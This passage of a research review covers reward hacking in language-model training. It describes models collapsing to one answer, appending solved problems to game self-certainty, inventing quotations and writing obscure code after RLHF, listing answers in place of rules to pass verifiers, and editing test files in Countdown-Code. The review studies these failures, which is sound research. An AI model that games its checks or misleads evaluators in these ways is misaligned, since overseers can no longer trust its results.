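How a run failed depended on the formula. Rewarding output probability made replies very short, because a product of probabilities shrinks with every token. A reply of 20 tokens at 95 per cent each has a probability of 0.36, while one of 200 tokens at 99 per cent each has only 0.13, even though the model is surer of every token. Dividing by length removes this bias but lets the model raise its reward by adding predictable text. Suppose a reply has 50 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 bits. If the model adds 150 tokens of repeated text at 0.02 bits each, the average falls to 0.14 bits.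 The two rewards that average in this way, negative entropy and average log-probability, both led to repetitive text. Runs that used majority vote or self-certainty declined more gradually and did not collapse within one pass.

Self-certainty has the most disputed record of the five. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which runs GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics (MATH500 and GSM8K) and on code (LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O):

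| Reward in training | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Known answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training with either of the rewards that needed no answers worked almost as well in mathematics as training with known answers, and self-certainty did clearly better on code. Part of the gain may come from learning to reply in the expected form. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B mostly produced repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2 per cent on GSM8K. It scored 71.1 per cent afterwards, and a model is unlikely to learn that much arithmetic from its own confidence.

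Zhao and colleagues also compared two ways of computing self-certainty. When a frozen copy of the starting model scored the rollouts, the policy learned within about 100 steps to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised the score, and accuracy collapsed. When the policy scored its own rollouts, training stayed stable. They concluded that letting the scorer change with the policy prevents the exploit.

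Later results contradict that conclusion. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also let the policy score itself, and performance collapsed in every setting they tried. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has extra training on mathematical text and did well with majority vote, collapsed after about 200 steps. Run length may explain part of the difference, since one pass through Zhao and colleagues' problems takes only 59 updates in their main setup. Zhao and colleagues also used a KL penalty five times as strong.

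A frozen model can be safer when it supplies answers instead of scores. Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the starting model once and trained on the stored results as if they were known answers. Training was much more stable than with votes retaken during training, and performance was comparable. A policy can earn the reward for a stored answer only by giving that answer, but it can raise a self-certainty score with any text that is predictable to the scorer.

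### One answer for every problem

Shafayat and colleagues saw a more complete failure with fresh votes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, with 32 rollouts per problem. On two of the sets, majority-vote training about matched the peak accuracy of training with known answers. On DAPO, the hardest set, accuracy on separate test problems also rose at first, peaking after 400 to 600 steps at three-quarters of the accuracy that training with known answers eventually reached. It then collapsed, just as the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped.

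After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every prompt. One prompt asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. Before training, the model had begun a sensible solution. Now it wrote a stray word and then the boxed answer 1. A policy that gives every problem the same answer earns the full reward because its answers always match.

The model's rollouts all agreed on the answer, but the tokens before the answer were close to random, so their entropy was high. In He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, by contrast, entropy fell faster than when the reward used known answers. Low entropy is therefore not a dependable warning sign of this kind of collapse.

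Rahman and colleagues describe a case in which a model could evidently still solve problems but gave the wrong final answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using majority votes as the reward. Performance improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, one question asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration. The model correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the correct formula for the maximum speed and again answered 0. Both replies earned the full reward because the vote counted only final answers, and all the rollouts had answered 0.

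Theorem 1 does not predict that a model will end up answering 1 or 0 to every problem. If its assumptions held for every problem, the policy would end up always giving the answer that was most common at the start, even where that answer was wrong. Its overall accuracy would rise to that of its original majority votes, which is usually higher than that of single rollouts, and then level off. For a model to answer 1 or 0 everywhere, the majority answer has to change on most problems, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

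The theorem treats each problem separately, but all the problems update the same network. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a hard set such as DAPO, it may be easier for the model to learn to give the same answer to every prompt than to become consistent on each problem by solving it. In support of this, they found no collapse when they trained for three passes on only the easiest third of DAPO. They got the same result when they picked the easy problems by how strongly the starting model's rollouts agreed, which requires no known answers.

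### How wrong votes can help with other problems

The shared network can also spread improvement. He et al. first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding average log-probability. Before and after each run, they checked the model's answer when it always picked the most probable next token. In 22 of the 25 runs, training made the model surer of that answer without changing whether it was right. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The direction of change depended on whether the highest-reward rollout was usually correct.

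Next they picked six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, and trained the model on each one alone. In every run, the model began solving two other problems it had been getting wrong. The choice of test problems weakens this evidence, because they were the same two that had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. In both, the model's most confident rollouts already tended to be correct.

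A larger test used 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong and appeared in more than 40 per cent of the rollouts. After 100 steps, the most common answer was still wrong on every problem. Accuracy nevertheless rose on two sets of competition problems, so the improvement did not come from correct labels.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the changes computed from many problems and applies the total to the whole network. In their measurements on several small models, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little harm by itself, but wrong votes matter if the errors from many of them push the network in the same direction.

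Suppose each of 256 problems contributes one unit in a shared, useful direction, for a total of 256. If 64 of them also have wrong votes, and each error is five units long but points in a random direction, the errors add up to about 5 × √64 = 40 units. If all the errors point the same way, they add up to 5 × 64 = 320 units and outweigh the useful part. The useful part grows in proportion to the batch size, while random errors grow only with its square root, so random errors matter less in larger batches, however common they are.

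To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the updates that majority votes and known answers would produce from the same rollouts. They measured the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For Qwen3-4B-Base, updates from known answers on two separate halves of the problems had a cosine of only 0.606, because much of each problem's contribution is specific to that problem. Replacing the known answers with votes in one half gave 0.600. After correcting for this variation between problems, they estimated the cosine between the two kinds of update at 0.999. For all five models tested, the estimate was 1 within the margin of error.

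They also flipped some of the correct rewards, using Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Flipping 20 per cent at random left the corrected cosine at about 1. Flipping the same share by length, taking the reward from the longest correct replies and giving it to the shortest wrong ones, lowered the cosine to 0.29. At 30 per cent, flipping by length turned the update slightly against the right direction, with a cosine of −0.13. This is strong evidence that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number.

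The comparison leaves out some of majority voting's worst errors, though. Wilson and colleagues excluded groups of rollouts that were all right or all wrong, because known answers produce no update from them. That left 164 of 256 problems for Qwen3-4B-Base. A majority vote can still produce an update from an excluded group, and if every rollout in the group is wrong, that update always reinforces a wrong answer.

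In actual training, majority-vote rewards corrected some of a model's answers on problems it never trained on. Wilson and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 134 difficult mathematics problems, and its majority answer was initially wrong on 66. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. About 4 per cent of the majority answers that were initially right became wrong.

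Training with known answers still worked better than training with votes. On a broader set of 500 problems, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with votes and to 84.5 per cent with known answers. The errors of successive steps also pointed slightly in the same direction, so they accumulated a little faster than random errors would. These results come from short runs on a single Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. The entropy of the vote-trained model rose sharply after step 15, and Wilson and colleagues did not study what happened next.

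Their account does suggest how a collapse might begin. If a policy starts to give the same wrong answer to many different problems, the errors push the updates in the same direction and no longer cancel out. Each update then makes that answer more common, so it is more likely to win the next round of votes and be rewarded. Nobody has yet measured the updates during a collapse to check this.

### Small problem sets and the collapse step

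The number of training problems also affects whether a run collapses. He et al. trained on sets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. The runs with 32 and 128 problems stayed stable, and those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, none of the runs with 32 problems collapsed and all of those with 512 did.

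With 32 problems, the model sees each one 600 times, and its rollouts soon agree on every answer, so the vote stops changing the policy. Shafayat et al. explain their own stable runs on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 the same way. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts still disagree. He et al. suggest instead that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The two explanations are compatible, since a policy that stops receiving updates also stops diverging from the starting model.

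This makes majority voting fairly safe for test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer without seeing the answers. Training can still stall on wrong answers. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on AIME 2024. The share of rollouts giving the majority answer rose much faster than in training with known answers and soon reached its limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. Across their experiments with this model, training on majority votes raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 7.5 to 22.1 per cent. Training on the known answers raised it to 62.7 per cent, but that figure is only an upper bound because the model had trained on the answers to its own test.

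What the model already knows also matters. Under majority-vote training on DAPO-17k, He and colleagues' rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost stopped agreeing with the known answers by step 200, and those for Llama-3.1-8B by step 40. For a version of the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, agreement stayed above 80 per cent throughout. This run shows no sign of the collapse that He and colleagues call inevitable. Llama-3.2-3B also improved under majority vote after Rahman and colleagues first trained it on mathematical text and worked solutions.

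He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary RLVR. They define the *model collapse step* as the step at which fewer than 1 per cent of the majority-vote rewards agree with the rewards that the known answers would give. Across seven models, with settings chosen to speed up collapse, it ranged from step 14 to step 195. Models that collapsed later gained more from training with known answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. It also predicted the gains better than a measure based on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

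The correlation comes from only seven models in three families, and a general difference between the families could produce much of it. As He and colleagues define it, the measure requires known answers, because without them nobody can tell when the rewards have stopped agreeing with the truth. They nevertheless list not needing known answers as one of its advantages.

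## Do human judges and reward models pay for sounding right?

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer to check against, and majority votes help little with advice or explanations, where two good replies rarely match. Developers instead use RLHF, in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences. If a trait sways the human judges without making a reply better, the reward model learns to reward it too.

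Training can turn judges' slight preference into something the policy does almost every time. Suppose judges compare replies that differ only in how confident they sound, and choose the confident one 60 per cent of the time. A reward model that predicts these choices exactly scores the confident reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. By the same formula as for majority votes, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β raises the odds of the confident reply by a factor of (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). If the policy starts from an even split, it ends up sounding confident 60 per cent of the time when β is 1, which matches the judges' rate, and 98 per cent of the time when β is 0.1.

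### Reward models score confident replies higher

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested existing reward models for this bias. They used RewardBench, a standard set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply, and added a confidence rating from 0 to 10 to every reply. In one test, the reward models compared two copies of the same reply, one with a random rating from 7 to 10 and the other with a rating from 0 to 3. They consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the reply was the worse one of its pair. When the better reply had the low rating and the worse reply had the high one, the models chose the worse reply much more often than they had without the ratings.

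All the reward models tested had the bias, to varying degrees. It was weaker without the instructions that explained the confidence scale. Preference data rarely contains a line like "Confidence: 8", so the unfamiliar format might partly explain the result.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, repeated the test with ordinary wording. They began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and others with "The answer is", and scored them with five reward models. One of the five, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. Its results were:

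| Test questions | Hedged wrong answer beats the same answer stated flatly | Hedged right answer beats a flat wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-MC (school arithmetic) | 0.7% | 26.5% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 2.4% | 46.3% |
| PlausibleQA (factual questions) | 8.3% | 66.8% |
| BigBench (mixed tasks) | 10.0% | 43.0% |

In arithmetic, a wrong answer stated without hedging beat a hedged right one almost three times out of four. Across the five models, hedging a right answer cut the rate at which it beat a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was smallest, at 9.4 points, for an older model that did no better than chance even when the right answer wasn't hedged.

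Some preference for directness is reasonable, since a plain correct answer is more useful than a hesitant one. But if a reward model's scores reflected its own reliability, most of that preference would disappear on questions it gets wrong. The Skywork model's preference barely shrank. On questions where it ranked the unhedged answers correctly, it scored the unhedged version of the right answer above the hedged one 93 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the test set. Where it ranked them wrongly, it still did so 87 to 100 per cent of the time.

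Fein and colleagues write that all five models prefer an unhedged wrong answer to a hedged one, but in their detailed results, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI chose the hedged version 62.6 per cent of the time on PlausibleQA. It preferred the unhedged version on the other three sets.

The AI model GPT-4V, by contrast, tended to prefer replies with more hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines a dataset of replies about images that GPT-4V rated. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. The comparison doesn't control for accuracy, so the hedged replies may have been better for other reasons. The hedges also included words like "likely" and "suggests", which can be part of a careful description of a picture, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" casts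 doubt on the whole answer.

A bias can reverse when developers try to remove it. Older reward models were known for favouring long replies, and the makers of newer ones curated their training data to prevent this. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models penalise length instead. The Allen Institute's model scored a correct arithmetic solution above a wrong one 81.2 per cent of the time, but only 56.2 per cent of the time after the researchers padded the correct solution with extra explanation.

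Even well-placed hedges lower approval. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging on exactly the turns where an agent was wrong lowered acceptance of those turns from 59 to 34 per cent, while acceptance of its correct turns barely changed. A user would want hedges to have this effect, but a policy trained on acceptance would lose 25 percentage points by hedging on its wrong answers and gain almost nothing on its correct ones.

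### Whether the bias reaches the policy

Leng and colleagues also used reward models with this bias to train two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF. They then asked the models to answer six sets of questions and give a confidence score for each answer. They write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their results are more mixed. When the models answered without first reasoning in writing, Llama3-8B's calibration error fell on four of the six sets, while Mistral-7B's rose on five, by less than 0.02 each time.

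The prompts in those runs never asked for a confidence score, so the responses seldom contained one for the reward model to reward. In a more informative run, the researchers kept the ordinary reward model but added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama3-8B's calibration error was 0.461 before RLHF, 0.425 after ordinary PPO, and 0.548 after the new run. The error was higher after the new run than after ordinary PPO on five of the six sets.

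The stated scores also no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.52 on every set, close to chance. On GSM8K the model got 10.5 per cent of the questions right and had a calibration error of 0.895. These add up to 1, as they would if the model had answered "10 out of 10" every time. It was already close to that on GSM8K before RLHF, but the change was large on most of the other sets. This is fairly direct evidence that a reward model's bias toward confidence can pass to the policy, at least in a small model from 2024 that has to state its confidence during training.

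### Why quality peaks while the score keeps rising

The damage from a flawed reward model depends on how strongly the policy optimises against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this relationship in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled the data for training proxy reward models, then scored the policies trained against those proxies.

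They describe the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. Relative to the starting score, it follows

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

best-of-n sampling: d (a − b d)

Best-of-n sampling involves no training and simply outputs whichever of the model's n replies has the highest proxy score. The constant a determines the early gains, and b determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them as the policy moves away from its starting point. Both constants depend on the reward model.

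Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for reinforcement learning at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gold score is back at its starting level at d = e^(a/b). Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the whole gain is gone when the KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. For best-of-n sampling the factor is 4. The proxy score keeps rising while the gold score falls, so the decline can't be seen from the proxy score.

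Random errors in the proxy would only slow the improvement, just as random wrong votes do little harm. Quality falls when some bad replies score higher than the good ones. Suppose a policy can give three kinds of reply:

- Weak replies make up 90 per cent of its output at the start, score 0, and are right 30 per cent of the time.
- Sound replies make up 9.9 per cent, score 2, and are right 80 per cent of the time.
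- Replies with convincing but invented evidence make up 0.1 per cent, score 3, and are right 10 per cent of the time.

Lowering the KL penalty step by step gives these best policies:

| KL divergence | Weak | Sound | Invented evidence | Average score | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 35% |
| 0.6 bits | 54% | 44% | 1% | 0.92 | 52% |
| 2.4 bits | 13% | 81% | 6% | 1.79 | 69% |
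| 3.6 bits | 2% | 82% | 17% | 2.13 | 67% |
| 6.3 bits | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.60 | 38% |
| 9.5 bits | 0% | 3% | 97% | 2.97 | 12% |

At first, good replies replace weak ones, and both the score and accuracy improve. Replies with invented evidence are too rare to matter at this stage, but they score highest, so they eventually replace the good replies. A developer who inspected a thousand outputs before training would have seen about one reply with invented evidence.

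In this example, the KL penalty only determines how far along the table the policy goes, and does not remove the peak. Similarly, Gao and colleagues report in their online summary, also called *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, that in practice penalising KL divergence did not improve the gold score a policy reached at a given divergence. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because reinforcement learning uses much more of it than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimisation.

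The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods train the policy directly on pairs of replies, and the policy's own probabilities then imply a score for each reply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of decline with these methods.

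Gao and colleagues' curve uses the gold model's score as the measure of true quality. Human judges may have the weaknesses that the reward model learned from them. If so, their approval could keep rising with the proxy score while quality falls.

### Judges with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three rewards: the true reward is whether an output is correct, the human reward is whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the training reward is the proxy used in training. They worried that a policy could learn to exploit the training reward in ways that also mislead people.

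The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, based on the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, based on APPS, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's unit tests, 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model, built on Llama-2-7B, separately with each of two reward models. One was specific to the task and predicted people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The other was general and came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. There was too little human data for a programming reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues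 gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated at 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. For each dataset, the evaluators judged the model's outputs on 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Evaluators reported 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent confidence that the output was correct, and confidence above 50 per cent counted as approval.

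| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved) rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points in programming. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They also approved more of the wrong arguments with 100 per cent confidence.

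Carelessness does not seem to explain the result. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors once the model had been trained with RLHF. The confidence figures are less dependable, because the payment scheme was designed to discourage people from answering "unsure".

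The evaluators' comments help explain why they approved. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model could begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented quotations were relevant. Programs written by the RLHF-trained model had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem had passed 58.3 per cent.

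As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness and repeated the human study with 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false positives increased far less than under the original reward. So the outputs became more misleading because of the original reward, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

They also tried to detect the wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations. Researchers at Anthropic had built such a probe for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It separated the flawed code from the rest almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993. On the models from this study, a strengthened version did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had a distinct planted behaviour for the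 probe to detect, while a model that writes a faulty program without representing it as faulty may not. The probe's success on a planted backdoor did not carry over to this case, but other probes might still work.

### Missing stories and a failed replication

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as standard RLHF, but that claim has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) reran the question-answering experiment, intending to build on it. With the original code and the general reward model, they reproduced the basic pattern of training reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter in about 98 per cent of its replies, whatever the question. Before RLHF, the model had already answered B 88.5 per cent of the time.

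They found in the code that the policy received only the first 482 tokens of each story. When they asked GPT-4o, it judged that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the shortened story did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. The policy therefore usually could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not check it, which left training to improve how plausible the argument sounded.

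Chandna and colleagues say the paper does not mention these choices. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, so readers could not tell from it what either model received.

They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can read much longer texts, and rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before answering. With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52 to about 50.

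In another run, Chandna and colleagues removed the story again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it did not fall as the reward rose. The missing stories therefore explain why the policy could not learn to answer correctly, but they cannot be the only cause of the original reward hacking, as the paper's summary claims. The change of model or prompts must have helped to stop it. The new prompts describe a checker that marks each quotation as genuine or not before the reward model sees it, and this alone would make invented evidence less rewarding. The researchers did not test the two changes separately, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

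The original team replied that they had intended the reward models' flaws to imitate flawed supervision, and that they had never prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded a model to deceive people. They argued that many developers shorten their training texts, and that real judges with little time cannot check a long article either. Earlier experiments with the same dataset had also withheld the passage from the judges.

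The reply is persuasive about intent, since nobody trained these models to deceive and a hackable reward does not by itself make an experiment artificial. It is less persuasive about realism. In the earlier experiments, judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a second debater who argued the opposite side. Wen and colleagues' own evaluators could search the passage for three minutes, which their reward model could not do. A developer who noticed that the policy was not given the text it was answering questions about would treat this as a bug.

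The criticism doesn't invalidate the human measurements, because the evaluators did approve more wrong answers after this training. For question answering, the measurements support a narrower conclusion than the paper's: if neither the policy nor the reward model can see the evidence, RLHF can make arguments more convincing without making them more correct. We can't infer much from them about how often this happens when both can see the evidence.

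The re-examination covers only the general reward model on question answering and includes no human study. It shows that accuracy can rise under better conditions, but not that the remaining wrong answers are easy to spot. If those answers became as convincing as in Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators would approve 70.2 per cent of them instead of 46.7. With accuracy up from 49 to 72 per cent, wrong answers that evaluators approved would still fall from about 24 to 20 per cent of all outputs. Users would be better off overall, but less likely to notice a wrong answer when they got one.

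The criticism weakens the programming result less. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. However, they did not rerun the experiment, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The reward came from two easy unit tests rather than a model of human preferences, and a policy trained to pass those tests also learned to pass the ones that hurried reviewers write.

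## How do models pass automatic checks without doing the task?

A verifier makes a *false positive* when it rewards an output that does not do the task, and a *false negative* when it rejects one that does. The reward-outcome gap is the percentage of all outputs that are false positives minus the percentage that are false negatives. Suppose 70 of 100 programs pass, 15 of them wrongly, and the verifier rejects 5 good ones. Then 60 programs are good, and the gap is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points.

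False positives do the most harm when the policy can produce them reliably, and any check on a finite number of known cases allows that. A longer version of the lookup table that passed three Fibonacci tests could pass a thousand. Hiding the tests works better than adding more, because the policy can't store answers it has never seen. With ten hidden yes-or-no cases, a program that guesses will pass all ten about once in a thousand attempts.

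Hidden tests are common in training for coding agents. Developers usually take a past bug from a public code repository, along with tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. The agent gets the old code and a description of the bug, and its reward depends on the tests. However, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that a badly prepared repository can still contain its later history, which may include the fix.

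*Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its training environments before the run and still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during it. Some public environments had leaked the answer. Others had ordinary faults, such as empty problem descriptions, so not all 305 fixes closed loopholes.

### A rule and a list

For some tasks, developers can't hide the test cases because they are part of the question. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles of this kind. The model reads descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to write a logical rule that explains the labels. A tiny version has two trains:

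- train0 has one car, car0, which is red. The train goes east.
- train1 has one car, car1, which is blue. The train goes west.

A model might be told to find the pattern that determines whether a train goes east or west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The model could also answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which ignores the instruction and only lists each train's direction.

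People can write the same rule in many ways, so the usual verifier checks how the answer classifies the trains rather than comparing its wording with a reference answer. An answer passes if it classifies every eastbound train and no westbound train as eastbound, so the rule and the list both pass.

Helff and colleagues then check the same answer against a renamed copy of the puzzle. Train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and the cars get new names too, but the colours stay the same.

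| Answer | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| "A train goes east if it has a red car" | Passes | Passes, because t1 has a red car |
| "train0 goes east, train1 goes west" | Passes | Fails, because it does not mention t1 |

One method counts an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle but fails on a renamed version. The method needs only the model's output, so it works on models whose weights and reasoning are private.

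Renaming doesn't catch every bad answer. An answer that fully described each eastbound train, including its colours, would still be a list, but it would pass both checks. So would a rule that fits these particular trains by coincidence. Catching such answers would require testing them on new trains.

The lists came in two forms. On one puzzle, GPT-5-mini named ten eastbound trains. On another, GPT-5 wrote something that looked like a general rule, but its conditions named individual cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that optimisation pressure may favour hiding the shortcut. That seems a lot to infer from the format, since the puzzle asked for a rule and any list written as a rule would look like this.

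### Shortcuts in finished models

The full test had 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. The results below count a puzzle as solved if the answer also passed after renaming. The last column also counts the shortcuts, which gives the score the usual verifier would have reported.

| Model | Shortcuts, all tiers | Hardest tier, solved | Hardest tier, usual verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
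| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 84 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5-nano | 368 | 3% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |

(The tier counts for GPT-5-mini at high effort add up to 83, not the 84 given in the text.)

When GPT-5-mini reasoned for longer, it took more shortcuts and also solved more puzzles honestly. GPT-5-nano is more alarming because it solved almost nothing on the hardest tier, yet the usual verifier would have ranked it well above GPT-5 there.

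Helff and colleagues classify eight models as not trained with RLVR, and none of the eight took a shortcut. The researchers conclude that only RLVR-trained models take shortcuts, but this comparison alone is weak support. They are presuming the classification of OpenAI's models, since the company has not published its training methods. Two open models that were trained with RLVR, Olmo-3 7B and Olmo-3 32B, also took no shortcuts. Olmo-3.1 32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer, took 13.

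A count of zero shortcuts doesn't prove that a model lacks the tendency either. GPT-5-mini took none at low effort and 84 at high effort, with the same weights. Three of the eight models without RLVR belong to the Ministral family, and only about half of their answers were valid logic, so they had fewer chances to pass, with or without a shortcut.

The models also differ in size, training data and how long they reason, and all the puzzles are about trains. Results can change from one model family to another. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce Højmark and colleagues' reward-seeking result with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

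### The same model under two verifiers

A training experiment in the same paper gives much better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues took Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a version of the model that had not yet gone through RLVR, and trained two copies on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. The usual verifier determined the reward for one copy, and the renaming check determined it for the other. Everything else was the same.

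Under the usual verifier, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, scores on the original puzzles kept rising while those on the renamed ones levelled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum reward of 10. In the run that rewarded passing the renaming check, the two scores stayed together throughout.

There was only one run per verifier, but the gap is large and the design rules out differences between model families. It also suggests that the problem is the combination of RLVR and a weak check, since the released Olmo-3 7B took no shortcuts on these puzzles after its developers' own RLVR. (It also solved very few of them.)

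Lists are most common on hard puzzles, partly because a shortcut grows faster in training when its pass rate is further above that of honest attempts. A correct list passes the usual verifier every time, however complicated the rule is. Its lead is therefore only 10 percentage points when honest attempts pass 90 per cent of the time, but 90 points when they pass 10 per cent of the time. Across all the finished models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones, although GPT-5-nano produced most of them.

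### A loophole that most models ignored

In the Countdown number game, players combine a set of numbers to reach a target. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the game into a coding task with a deliberate loophole. The model gets a problem file and a test file, and it can edit both. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes. A separate program, not used in training, checks the arithmetic against the original problem. This makes the true success rate easy to measure exactly, which is rare in coding tasks.

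Of eight small open models trained with GRPO, only two learned to cheat, which they did by altering the files. The other six got better at the game itself, even though they could have altered the files at any time.

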